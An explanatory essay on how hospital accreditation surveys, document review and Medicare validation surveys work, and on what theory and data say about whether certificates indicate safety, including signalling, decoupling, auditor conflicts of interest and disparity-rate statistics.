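# Can accreditation and document review verify that an organisation is able to operate safely?

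## What accreditors, document reviewers and visiting peers examine

Many industries ask outsiders to judge whether an organisation can operate safely. Hospitals, nuclear power stations, laboratories and factories admit reviewers, who compare what they read and see with written standards, then grant or withhold a status that the organisation can show to customers, insurers and governments. This is usually called accreditation when a recognised body makes the judgement and renews it periodically. Accreditors rely heavily on document review, in which they check policies, procedures and records without testing whether people work as the documents describe. Many add a peer site visit, in which practitioners from similar organisations spend some days on the premises, interviewing staff and watching them work.

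Several terms overlap with accreditation. Certification is an auditor's written statement that a product, or an organisation's management system, conforms to a named standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI systems. Licensing is a government's permission to operate. A licence is based on minimum requirements, and nobody may provide the service without one, as the Ethiopian Ministry of Health explains to health workers in *Quality Management*. In a government inspection, officials check compliance with the law and can start enforcement if they find a breach. In direct verification, an outsider tests, measures, checks the logs or inspects the process unannounced, and so does not have to rely on the organisation's own account.

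The meaning of "accreditation" varies a good deal. In ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the international vocabulary for this field, it applies only to auditors. *Accreditation*, by the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X, reproduces the definition, under which an outside body attests that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. By that definition, an American hospital's accreditation would be a certification, which is what the French call theirs. Haute Autorité de Santé's *The certification of hospitals for quality of care* describes a scheme much like American accreditation, except that French law requires every hospital to take part.

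### Four questions about one procedure

An auditor examining a hospital's infection control can ask whether the hospital has a plan, whether the plan would prevent infections if everyone followed it, whether staff do follow it, including on the night shift, and whether fewer patients catch infections as a result.

A hospital can have a sound infection-control plan that its nurses ignore, or its nurses can carefully follow a plan that misses the main route of infection. A reviewer can confirm from a desk, in minutes, that a plan exists, but showing that it prevents infections takes reliable counts over months or years and a comparison with hospitals that did something else.

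### A hospital survey from application to renewal

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit body, accredits most of the American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its 629-page *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, which has applied since January 2026, contains the instructions for its site visits, called surveys. The organisation posts the guide on its website for both surveyors and hospitals (Carina Stanton, *Joint Commission reports on updated Survey Process Guide*, 2025), so a hospital can prepare from the same text that its examiners use.

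The cycle begins with an electronic application in which the hospital describes its size and services. The Joint Commission uses it to decide how many surveyors to send, what skills they need and how long they will stay. Before they travel, the surveyors read the application, earlier survey reports, the results of government complaint inspections and the hospital's performance data. They also compare the hospital's website with the services it declared.

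In many schemes the applicant then scores itself against the standards. American hospitals can pay accreditors or independent consultants to do this in a mock survey, which ends in a written list of findings. Hospitals also plan who will greet the surveyors, escort them and help them with patient records.

Document review starts on the first morning, when the surveyors ask for the hospital's licence, the medical staff's bylaws, the infection-control plan, the discharge planning process, an organisational chart and a floor plan. They also ask for evidence that the hospital requires every patient to be under a physician's care, which does not show that every patient is. Later they check personnel files for licences and training, maintenance records for equipment checks, and staffing documents for the number of nurses on duty. For policy manuals, they confirm with the person in charge of the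 area that the manuals are current. Much of this shows only whether a procedure exists. Maintenance and staffing records, if accurate, also give some evidence of whether staff follow it.

Before the survey begins, other people have largely settled whether the procedure is well designed. The Joint Commission develops its standards with a committee of experts and stakeholders that includes government, hospitals and consumers, according to *Medicare* (2004) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Surveyors judge whether a hospital meets those standards, so a hospital that faithfully meets a poor standard will pass, although surveyors have some room to judge design on the spot, for example when they read the hospital's annual infection risk assessment or ask its leaders about their priorities.

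Reviewers use the site visit to find out whether staff follow procedures. A hospital team includes at least one nurse and a specialist in fire and building safety. A visit can take five days, as Stefanacci told the medical staff of his Californian hospital in *Preparing for the Joint Commission*. In the main method, called a tracer, a surveyor picks a current patient and follows that person's care through the hospital, reading the chart, watching treatment and talking to the patient and the staff involved.

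The Joint Commission requires a sample of at least 10 per cent of a hospital's average number of inpatients, with a minimum of 30 inpatient records (20 at small general hospitals). A hospital averaging 400 inpatients must therefore provide at least 40 records, and one averaging 150 must provide at least 30. The sample must include at least one patient from each nursing unit. In large hospitals, surveyors visit every place where staff give anaesthesia or deep sedation, but they need to visit only one of six ordinary medical and surgical wards that provide the same type of care, unless something concerns them. The Joint Commission prefers the records of current inpatients because surveyors can compare them with the patients themselves.

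Interviews are short and concrete. To learn whether a staff member knows the disaster procedure, the surveyor might ask, "If you smelled smoke, what would you do?" A good answer is evidence that the person knows the procedure, and somewhat weaker evidence of what they would do in a fire.

Observation comes closest to direct verification. A surveyor who finds an out-of-date drug in the pharmacy and asks the pharmacist to confirm the date has checked the process directly, and so has a building specialist who looks above the ceiling to see what the structure is made of. However, staff may wash their hands more carefully than usual when they know a surveyor is watching. An accreditation survey mixes observation with less direct evidence, and calling it a survey does not show how much of each it contains.

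Results get the least independent scrutiny. Surveyors ask for the past 12 months of infection surveillance data, which the hospital itself collected. They also hold a session on quality improvement with the hospital's staff to assess how the hospital uses its figures to monitor and improve care. Surveyors therefore check whether the hospital measures its safety, but they rely mostly on the hospital's own data to judge how safe it is.

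On the last day the team drafts its report. Each breach of a requirement becomes a "requirement for improvement", which surveyors place on a grid according to how likely it is to hurt someone (low, moderate or high) and how widespread it is (limited, a pattern or widespread). Hospitals can use the grid to decide what to fix first, but its scores play no part in the accreditation decision.

A separate scale matters more for Medicare's purposes. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, restates it. A standard-level deficiency is a lesser breach. A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the hospital's capacity to provide adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. Immediate jeopardy is a breach that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury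 or death.

The hospital then has to correct what the surveyors found. It often shows that it has done so by submitting written evidence of compliance, so the follow-up to a visit can be a document review. After a condition-level finding, surveyors return within 45 days. Once the hospital meets all the requirements, the accreditor accredits it and may recommend it to Medicare.

Between full surveys, surveillance consists mainly of complaint investigations by the accreditor or a state agency. CMS also orders validation surveys, in which a government team checks the accreditor's work on a sample of hospitals. These teams have found serious deficiencies that the accreditor missed. The next full survey must take place within 36 months of the last and, according to CMS, usually happens after 32 to 36 months.

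### Which visits come as a surprise

Until the mid-2000s, the Joint Commission told hospitals in advance about routine surveys. According to a 2004 GAO report, it planned to switch to unannounced visits in 2006. It now describes its hospital surveys as unannounced, with some exceptions. Surveyors who investigate complaints also arrive without warning.

Hospitals sometimes have warning of "unannounced" surveys, though. CMS found that some accreditors gave up to 60 minutes' notice, let hospitals name "blackout" dates on which they did not want a visit, or came in the same week or month of every cycle. Some hospitals could guess the date from a routine call about an unpaid invoice or a change of address. Stefanacci opens a message to his medical staff by telling them that the hospital is entering the window for its unannounced survey.

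CMS has added a definition to federal regulation, effective 16 June 2027, that prohibits any advance notice and requires accreditors to vary their timing. The Joint Commission had already dropped blackout dates by November 2025, when *Joint Commission's Accreditation 360* (Morrissey, 2025) summarised the change for hospital quality managers.

Hospitals objected to the definition. One commenter argued that even 24 hours is too short for preparations that would change the outcome, and that some notice would let the right people be present to answer questions. Others worried about impostors with forged surveyor badges. CMS replied that an hour is enough to adjust schedules or tidy the environment, and that hospitals without private accreditation had reported no impostors, though state inspectors visit them with no notice. CMS has the stronger argument on staffing, since a manager can call in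 extra nurses within a day. Notice of an hour or a day matters much less for problems that take months to fix, such as a missing maintenance programme. CMS also concedes that a 36-month limit gives any hospital a rough idea of when to expect a visit.

### Capacity on paper, performance on the ward

Safety capacity is the people, procedures, equipment and authority an organisation would need to prevent or contain harm. Measured performance is what observers record, including injuries, deaths, violations and whether controls work when tested. Medicare's definition of a serious deficiency leans towards capacity, because a hospital can fail without having hurt anybody if surveyors conclude that it could not provide adequate care.

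Reviewers have good reasons to look at capacity. Fires and mass-casualty emergencies are rare, so a five-day visit will almost never coincide with one, and a hospital with no recent disaster may just have been lucky. Performance data can be misleading or missing, because death rates depend on how ill patients were on arrival and, according to Global Health eLearning Center material on evaluating health services, even the clinic itself often lacks objective information on quality.

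Capacity, however, concerns what would happen, and reviewers have few ways to observe that. They can watch a drill, question staff or study how the hospital handled a past emergency. Otherwise they read the emergency plan, the training certificates, the staffing schedule and the generator's maintenance log, and infer that the hospital would cope. That inference is sound only if the documents are accurate, the plan is adequate and people under pressure do what they were trained to do.

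### Who sets the standard, who pays, who reads the report

The organisation under review usually pays for the review. American accreditors charge hospitals a fee, and some also sell them consulting on how to pass. CMS notes that, in most cases, accreditors' board members have interests in or relationships with facilities that their organisation accredits, often as chief executives or senior managers. Surveyors often have a second job in health care, which is partly what makes them peers and gives them their expertise. CMS recently found two surveyors who also worked for a facility that their own accreditor was reviewing.

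When CMS asked for comments on accreditors' paid consulting in 2018, about half of the 128 respondents, mostly accreditors and their clients, saw no conflict of interest. They pointed to internal firewalls and argued that the body that wrote a standard is best placed to explain it. CMS decided that firewalls were not enough. From June 2027 an accreditor may still charge a hospital for accreditation, but may not sell it consulting before its initial survey or in the 12 months before a resurvey. It may sell consulting in the two years after each survey.

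The hospital's leaders see the results first. Surveyors offer the chief executive a private briefing, and the hospital then chooses which staff attend the closing conference. Medicare can obtain the full report, but patients usually learn only whether the hospital is accredited.

Accreditation is valuable to hospitals because Medicare accepts it in place of a state inspection. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety rules known as conditions of participation. The Louisiana Department of Health's *Hospital (Accrediting Organizations)* tells local providers that they can prove this through a survey by either a state agency acting on behalf of CMS or a CMS-approved accreditor. If the accreditor does the survey, CMS may "deem" the hospital compliant.

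Until 2010 federal law gave the Joint Commission's hospital programme this power directly, and GAO complained in 2004 that CMS could not restrict or remove it. A 2008 act ended this special status from July 2010, as CMS explained to state agencies. The Joint Commission must now apply for approval like its competitors, for terms of up to six years, and CMS checks that its standards meet or exceed Medicare's.

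The regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, defines a deemed hospital as one that has "voluntarily applied for, and received, accreditation". Accreditation is voluntary only in the sense that the hospital could have chosen state inspectors instead. With neither, it would have to give up its Medicare income. Some other types of provider do not have that choice, because by statute they can join Medicare only through an accreditor. A company is in much the same position when an insurer or a large customer makes a certificate a condition of business. The government also keeps some oversight of deemed hospitals. A hospital that refuses a validation survey, or refuses to let its accreditor release the latest report to CMS, counts as non-compliant for that reason alone.

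## Why a certificate might or might not indicate safety

An accredited site might be less likely to hurt someone than an unaccredited one for two reasons. Organisations that were already safe may be more likely to obtain accreditation, which is a selection effect, or the work of becoming accredited may make them safer, which is a treatment effect. Sceptics doubt both for reasons including paperwork that nobody follows and auditors who depend on their clients for income.

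### Who finds the standard cheap to meet

The selection argument comes from labour economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education each has. Applicants in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and those in Group II are worth 2. An amount of education y costs a Group I applicant y and a Group II applicant y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

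Education below the threshold, y*, does not raise an applicant's pay, and education beyond it adds nothing more, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly y*. Someone in Group I gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and will not study if y* is above 1. Someone in Group II gets 2 − y*/2 with education, and will study if y* is below 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants, those in Group II, study. The employer's belief that educated people are worth more therefore proves correct, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

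The same reasoning applies to safe and unsafe factories seeking accreditation instead of applicants seeking education. A factory that already trains its staff, services its machines and logs its near misses has little left to do except collect the records, while one that does none of this would have to set it all up first. With the threshold at 1.5, the safe factory ends up with 1.25 if it seeks accreditation and 1 if it does not. The unsafe factory would end up with 0.5 if it sought accreditation, so it does not apply.

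Accreditation indicates safety only if being safer makes it easier to obtain. Spence noted that one kind of ability can make a signal easier to acquire while another does not. A consultant can sell the same infection-control manual to a good hospital and a bad one, and a large compliance department makes any document review easier. If reviewers read only the manual, accreditation will mostly sort hospitals by their skill with paperwork. But a hospital that runs fire drills has an advantage when surveyors question its staff.

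The size of the reward also matters. In Spence's example, reaching the threshold raises an applicant's pay by 1. If the reward is G instead, the threshold must lie between G and 2G, by the same algebra. So if a big customer starts to insist on a certificate, a standard that used to deter unsafe factories may stop doing so unless the certifier raises it. For an American hospital the reward includes its Medicare income, which gives even a bad hospital a strong reason to do whatever it takes to pass.

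The treatment argument is that preparing for accreditation can itself make an organisation safer. If a hospital fixes the failings found in a mock survey, patients benefit whatever happens in the real one. Managers can also learn from a standard about hazards they had not thought of, and use an upcoming survey to help win money for repairs. Gains such as a new sprinkler system should last, but clearing a backlog of equipment checks through overtime may help only for a while.

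Spence allowed that education might also be productive. He noted that if it is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will get it, and it may stop distinguishing one applicant from another. By the same logic, if an accreditation scheme greatly improved its members, outsiders could learn very little from accreditation about which members were best.

### Accredited sites can be safer although accreditation changed nothing

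Suppose 100 factories are careful and 100 are careless. On average, a careful factory has 2 serious injuries a year and a careless one has 6. Accreditation is voluntary, 80 careful and 20 careless factories obtain it, and it doesn't change how any of them work. The accredited factories then have 80 × 2 + 20 × 6 = 280 injuries a year, or 2.8 each. The 100 unaccredited factories have 20 × 2 + 80 × 6 = 520, or 5.2 each.

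An insurer who knows nothing else about these factories should charge the accredited ones less, because an accredited factory has an 80 per cent chance of being careful, compared with 50 per cent for a factory picked at random. This is true whatever the reason for the difference. But if a minister made accreditation compulsory, hoping to cut average injuries at the unaccredited factories from 5.2 a year to 2.8, the factories would still have 800 injuries a year in total. The insurer would also be worse off, because an accredited factory would no longer be more likely to be careful than any other.

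A useful comparison is a scheme in which accreditation does have a small effect, preventing 10 per cent of injuries at each accredited site.

| Scheme | Effect on each accredited site | Injuries per accredited site | Injuries per unaccredited site | Average over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | none | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Compulsory | none | 4.0 | no such sites | 4.0 |
| Voluntary | 10% fewer injuries | 2.52 | 5.2 | 3.86 |
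| Compulsory | 10% fewer injuries | 3.6 | no such sites | 3.6 |

In the third row, accredited factories have about half as many injuries as the rest, but accreditation prevented only a tenth of the injuries they would otherwise have had. Attributing the whole gap to accreditation would overstate its effect about fivefold. In the fourth row, accreditation does not help an insurer choose between factories, but the law has made every factory safer. Whether accreditation is informative is a separate question from whether it is worth requiring, and the answers can differ.

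A badge can also stop being informative even if no law requires it. Spence described an equilibrium in which everyone acquires the signal, which in his model is education. Suppose half the applicants are in each group, and the employer pays 1.5, the average worth of an applicant, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education, and 1 to anyone with less. Group I applicants then net 1.1 by studying and Group II applicants net 1.3, more than the 1 they would get without it, so everybody studies and the employer learns nothing. Since every applicant has the education, the employer also never finds out whether people without it are really worth only 1. Spence concluded that a useless prerequisite could persist indefinitely.

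Compulsory accreditation still provides some information if the accreditor is willing to fail applicants. Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless factories must all apply, and 99 per cent of the careful ones and 95 per cent of the careless ones pass. An accredited factory then has a 51 per cent chance of being careful, barely above the 50 per cent for all factories. A factory that was refused has only a 17 per cent chance. When nearly everyone passes, an outsider learns much more from a refusal than from an award.

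### Procedures for visitors, and work reshaped for auditors

Sociologists have a more basic objection, that the documents may have little to do with the work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because laws, professions and public opinion expect them to. Doing so brings legitimacy and money whether or not the work improves. No Smoking signs protect a firm against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them.

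General rules often suit the actual job badly, as when a conventional treatment makes little sense for a particular patient. An organisation would lose support if it rejected the rule, and would undermine its legitimacy if it admitted ignoring it. Decoupling is more comfortable. The organisation keeps the formal procedure for outsiders to see and lets staff work out informally what to do. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to avoid close inspection and outsiders to go along with this. They named accrediting agencies among those who accept credentials at face value.

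Meyer and Rowan explicitly rejected the view that their theory describes fraud. They thought that committed staff often kept the work running smoothly behind the official procedures, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations were less effective overall. Nurses on a ward, for example, might prevent infections very well through habits that nobody wrote down. Decoupling therefore doesn't imply that accredited sites are more dangerous than others, but it is a reason to expect sites with nearly identical manuals to differ widely in what their staff do. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the manuals about whether a site is safe.

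Meyer and Rowan supported this with examples and earlier research, and offered their main claims as hypotheses for others to test. They also expected decoupling to vary. Car makers have less scope for it than schools, because customers can inspect a car but a school's results are hard to appraise. Readiness for a rare disaster seems more like schooling in this respect, since almost nobody sees whether it works. However, surveyors on a tracer see some of the work itself, so the theory should apply less to a tracer than to a desk review.

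Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argues in *The Audit Society* (1999) that audits change the work they examine. Organisations formalise what they do so that an auditor can check it, and they absorb the auditor's values, often with harmful side effects. This makes them easier to audit but not necessarily better.

A nurse who must sign a form every two hours to confirm that she has checked a patient will probably sign more forms, and she may well check more often. She will also have less time to sit with a patient who seems slightly confused, a change that no form records. If Power is right, the recorded part of her job improves at the expense of the unrecorded part, whereas if Meyer and Rowan are right, the ward's staff complete the forms but work as they did before.

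Power later became more cautious. In *The audit society*, an essay of second thoughts, Power (2000) conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. Two decades later, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) described auditing as not inherently destroying value and said it may add to it. Josephine Maltby of the York Management School disagreed with Power in a working paper, *There is no such thing as audit society*, but acknowledged that his terms had spread well beyond accounting. Power's argument is best treated as a plausible hypothesis that needs testing scheme by scheme.

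### An auditor who needs the client, and a finding that ages

Even with a good standard that staff follow, certification is only as useful as the auditor's willingness to report breaches. That willingness may weaken when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If it fails the factory, there is a 40 per cent chance that the factory moves to a competitor, so the certifier's expected loss is $200,000. If it passes an unsafe factory and is found out, it loses $5 million in lawsuits and business. With a 2 per cent chance of being found out, the expected loss is $100,000, so the certifier is better off financially passing the factory. With a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss rises to $250,000, and it is better off failing the factory.

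These figures are invented, but they show what matters: the value of the contract, how easily the client can leave, and how likely anyone is to check the auditor's work. The certifier can be lenient without anyone lying, by sending a less experienced assessor, sampling fewer records or accepting a manager's explanation without following it up.

Concern for reputation, the usual reason given for trusting certifiers, probably restrains gross dishonesty better than it restrains mild leniency. Spence argued that job applicants rarely enter the market often enough to build a reputation for honesty, whereas someone who expects to return has a reason to report accurately. Certifiers do return every year, but they return to their clients, some of whom would rather have a lenient auditor. The insurers and customers who want a strict one seldom learn which certificates were wrong, particularly when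 accidents are rare. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the theory by changing how environmental auditors were chosen and paid.

A site that deserved to pass a strict audit can still deteriorate before the next one. Suppose that a site in good order has a 1 per cent chance each month of falling below the standard, perhaps because a good maintenance manager leaves, and that nobody corrects the problem until the next visit. About 11 per cent of the sites that deserved to pass will have fallen below the standard after a year, and about 30 per cent after the 36 months that Medicare allows between full hospital surveys, but their certificates will not have changed.

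### What a hundred accident-free years can show

Counting accidents can show whether a certificate indicates safety, without any theory, when the harms are common, such as infections, but for rare disasters the numbers are nearly always too small.

Assume that each site has the same probability p of a serious accident in any year, and that accidents are independent of one another. The probability of no accidents in n site-years is then (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could be, look for the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

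(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 100 site-years without an accident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/100, or 3 per cent a year. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out the exact formula for small medical trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 2.95 per cent. The accident-free record is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about one accident every 34 site-years, or about three accidents a year in an industry with 100 such sites.

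Lowering the bound to one accident in 1,000 site-years requires 3,000 site-years without an accident, and lowering it to one in 10,000 requires 30,000. A single site that completes a three-year accreditation cycle without an accident provides only three site-years (n = 3). That is too few for the approximation, and the exact formula gives a bound of 63 per cent a year.

The same applies to surgery. When surgeons began to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) warned them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that an event absent from a series could still happen.

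Comparing accredited and unaccredited sites is harder still. Even if accreditation halved the annual risk of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a study with 100 site-years in each group would have a 22 per cent chance of recording no disasters in either. By the usual sample-size formula, a study would need roughly 4,700 site-years in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

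The calculation also makes the data look stronger than they are, because ten years at one site, with the same managers and the same ageing boiler, are not ten independent trials. Sites that share a supplier can fail for the same reason. A count of zero also depends on how carefully anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. Accreditation can itself distort comparisons of injury counts. If a scheme requires hospitals to set up incident reporting, accredited hospitals may record more injuries than others even if they cause fewer.

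The upper bound is also a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using whatever else is known. Suppose that long experience of an industry amounts to about one accident in 1,000 site-years. Adding 100 accident-free years at accredited sites lowers the estimate to one in 1,100, far below the rule's 3 per cent. Those years change the estimate by only 9 per cent, so nearly all the confidence comes from knowing the industry rather than from the accredited sites' record.

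### Which observations would tell the theories apart

Disasters are too rare to study by counting them, so researchers have to use more common measures, such as breaches found in inspections, infections, minor injuries and test results. These may not track disasters closely, but the theories make different predictions about them that investigators can check.

| If this is the main thing going on | An investigator should find |
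|---|---|
| Signalling | Accredited sites were already safer before they applied. Sites picked by lot for accreditation do no better than the rest. |
| Improvement through preparation | Sites improve once they start to prepare, including sites picked by lot, and the gains last between visits. |
| Decoupling | Documents improve, but unannounced observers see the same work as before. Sites with similar manuals differ widely in practice. |
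| Auditable instead of better | Recorded tasks improve and unrecorded tasks get worse. |
| Conflict of interest | Auditors whom the site chooses and pays report fewer breaches than independent auditors who visit the same site at about the same time. |
| Ageing findings | Unannounced inspectors find more breaches the longer it is since the last audit. |

Several of these can be true of the same scheme, and some are easy to confuse. Accredited sites would be safer than others under both signalling and improvement, so comparing safety records is not enough to distinguish the two. Comparing sites before and after accreditation can also mislead if sites tend to apply when they are already improving. Choosing at random which sites go through accreditation avoids both problems.

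A second inspection by a different team can expose a weak first audit if it comes soon enough. A blocked fire exit found a year later may be a new obstruction. But if the second team finds, within a few weeks, a boiler that nobody has serviced for two years, the first team either missed the problem or chose not to report it.

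## Second inspections of organisations that had just passed

For decades, state teams carried out Medicare's validation surveys, which were second inspections made within weeks of the accreditor's visit. Congress ordered them in 1972 to check the Joint Commission's hospital surveys and later extended them to the other accreditors. They are the most direct evidence available on what a site visit misses.

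CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) explains the procedure. CMS draws the sample from schedules that the accreditors submit each month. State inspectors then carry out a full on-site survey within 60 days after the accreditor finishes, without knowing what it found. If they find a condition-level deficiency, CMS removes the hospital's deemed status and puts it under state supervision until it complies. A hospital that takes too long to comply can lose its place in Medicare.

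CMS staff then compared the two reports. When GAO studied the process in 2004, two nurses or similar experts handled the findings on patient care, and two building engineers or similar experts handled those on the premises. Working without a written protocol, they judged whether a problem found by the state team had probably existed when the accreditor visited. CMS counted any condition-level deficiency as missed if the accreditor had reported nothing comparable, and it let the Joint Commission dispute the results.

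CMS counts a whole survey as a miss even if the accreditor found two of the three serious deficiencies that state inspectors found. But it gives an accreditor full credit for citing a serious problem as a minor one.

### 19 per cent missed or 37 per cent caught

CMS summarises the comparison as a disparity rate, which is the number of facilities where the accreditor missed problems that the state found, divided by the number of facilities surveyed. The federal regulation, as CustomsMobile reprinted it in February 2026, gives a hypothetical example. State teams survey 200 accredited facilities and find 60 out of compliance with at least one Medicare condition, but the accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of those 60. The accreditor missed 38, so the disparity rate is 38/200, or 19 per cent.

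Nineteen per cent sounds like an accreditor that gets it right four times out of five. But the accreditor detected only 22 of the 60 failing facilities, which is 37 per cent. The two figures differ because the disparity rate is divided by all 200 facilities, including the 140 that had nothing to find. It is the share of facilities that are failing multiplied by the share of those that the accreditor misses:

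0.30 × 0.63 = 0.19

An outsider might also want to know how likely a facility is to be non-compliant when the accreditor has found nothing seriously wrong there. If the accreditor raised no false alarms, the 22 were the only facilities it cited. That leaves 178 without a finding, of which 38, or 21 per cent, are non-compliant. Before the accreditor's visit the chance was 30 per cent, so a clean report lowers it, but by much less than most people would expect. If the accreditor had also wrongly cited 20 compliant facilities, the chance after a clean report would be 24 per cent.

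The disparity rate is a fair measure of how many facilities still have serious problems that the accreditor missed, but it doesn't show well how good the accreditor is at finding such problems. If the 22 facilities correct their problems and all 200 remain accredited, 19 per cent of the accredited facilities will still have a serious problem that nobody has told them about.

CMS nevertheless used this rate to judge accreditors. Under its regulations, a rate of 20 per cent or more triggers a review of the accreditor's authority. A CMS official told GAO that the threshold had no empirical basis and reflected what the agency thought Congress would accept. GAO showed that an accreditor could miss most failing hospitals and still stay below it. If state teams fail 100 hospitals out of 200 and the accreditor had caught 30 of them, the rate is 35 per cent. If they fail 50 out of 200 and it had caught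 15, the rate is under 18 per cent, although the accreditor caught 30 per cent of the failing hospitals both times. In an extreme example, an accreditor that missed all 14 failing hospitals in a sample of 79 would have a satisfactory rate of 18 per cent. Where fewer than a fifth of facilities are failing, an accreditor could pass this test without inspecting any of them.

### What the state teams found

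GAO examined 500 validation surveys from fiscal years 2000 to 2002, in which state teams reinspected hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. The state teams found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, or 31 per cent. The Joint Commission had failed to identify 123 of those 157 hospitals, or 78 per cent, as having serious deficiencies. It had missed 167 of the 241 individual deficiencies, or 69 per cent.

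By the same arithmetic as before, 466 of the 500 hospitals had no matching finding from the Joint Commission, and 123 of those, or 26 per cent, were failing. Without any survey, an outsider would have put the chance that a hospital was failing at 31 per cent, so for these hospitals a report without a serious finding was barely informative.

GAO noted that the 241 deficiencies amounted to about 2 per cent of the 11,000 requirements that state teams had checked. But the requirements are broad. One covers a hospital's whole nursing service, for example, so a single failure can affect many patients. At one Texas hospital in 2000, the state team found failures that the Joint Commission had missed. Staff were not preparing and giving drugs as the law required, and nobody was adequately supervising the outside nurses who worked there.

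The Joint Commission's disparity rate was above 20 per cent in all three years. CMS could not act because federal law still gave the Joint Commission its special status. Later reports to Congress show no improvement. According to CMS, disparity rates for most types of facility have exceeded an acceptable level since fiscal 2000. The hospital rate was 42 per cent in fiscal 2019 and 45 per cent in fiscal 2020. CMS suspended the surveys on 4 March 2020 because of the pandemic and carried out none in fiscal 2021, so its September 2025 report has no newer figure.

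The results for fiscal 2019, the last full year, show how little the published rate has to do with detection.

| Type of facility, fiscal 2019 | Validation surveys | Failing, according to state teams | Missed by the accreditor | Disparity rate | Share of failing facilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
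| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors of home health agencies missed the same share of failing organisations as accreditors of hospitals, although their disparity rate was a fifth as high. Hospice accreditors missed every failing organisation, yet their disparity rate was still below the 20 per cent threshold. CMS attributes the low rates for home health agencies and hospices to staff working mostly in patients' homes, which leaves few or no buildings to fail an inspection.

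The all-or-nothing rule inflates the figures in the last column, because it can count a facility as "missed" even when the accreditor found most of what was wrong. The rule matters most where state teams list many deficiencies. In fiscal 2020 the Joint Commission's disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals was 100 per cent, although it had reported some of the same problems as the state team at all five hospitals surveyed.

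The disparity rate for hospitals rose from about 25 per cent in GAO's sample (123 out of 500) to 42 per cent in fiscal 2019, mostly because state teams failed more hospitals. They failed 31 per cent of Joint Commission hospitals in GAO's sample and 49 per cent (43 out of 88) in fiscal 2019. If the Joint Commission had still missed 78 per cent of these failing hospitals, the disparity rate would have risen to 38 per cent. The rest of the increase came from the Joint Commission missing a larger share, 37 of the 43, or 86 per cent. The hospitals may have become worse or the state teams stricter, and the disparity rate does not show which.

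From 2009 CMS also graded the accreditors on their paperwork, such as whether their letters to hospitals contained all the required information. Their average quarterly scores on that measure ranged from 92 to 97 per cent between fiscal 2017 and 2019. CMS acknowledged in 2020 that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance.

Accreditors also rarely deny accreditation. In fiscal 2021 the Joint Commission reported 913 hospital surveys and four denials. Hospitals are normally allowed to correct the problems surveyors find, so a low denial rate is compatible with strict inspection. But CMS says some accreditors have graded serious findings as less serious, which may reduce the number of denials.

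### Sprinklers, exits and infections

Accreditors most often missed problems with the building. Of the 167 deficiencies that the Joint Commission missed in GAO's sample, 87 concerned the physical environment, which includes fire safety. It missed 81 per cent of the serious physical environment deficiencies. In fiscal 2019 state teams failed 31 hospitals on the physical environment, and accreditors had missed the problem, at least in part, at 24. In the five months of fiscal 2020 before the suspension, they missed it at all 17 hospitals that failed.

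Within the fire code, five categories made up 62 per cent of what accreditors missed at hospitals in those two years: fire and smoke barriers, sprinklers, escape routes, electrical systems and hazardous areas. State inspectors cited sprinkler problems 165 times, and accreditors had missed 53 of them.

This was partly because the two teams worked differently. State agencies usually sent inspectors to do a separate fire-safety survey. At the time of GAO's study, the Joint Commission relied on the hospital's assessment of itself, a tour of the building and whatever else its surveyors noticed. If a hospital was keeping to a correction plan that the Joint Commission had approved, surveyors did not record the outstanding fire-safety deficiencies. In 2002, CMS asked the Joint Commission to require that qualified people, such as fire marshals or architects, carry out the self-assessments. The Joint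 Commission replied that its existing, more general requirement was enough.

A reviewer could easily have found some of the missed problems from documents alone. In 2000, state inspectors found that an Alabama hospital had not had its fire alarms, extinguishers and sprinklers inspected every year as required. An hour spent reading the maintenance records might have revealed this. The visiting team missed a problem that the documents, or their absence, should have shown, even though site visits are often justified as a way to find what documents conceal.

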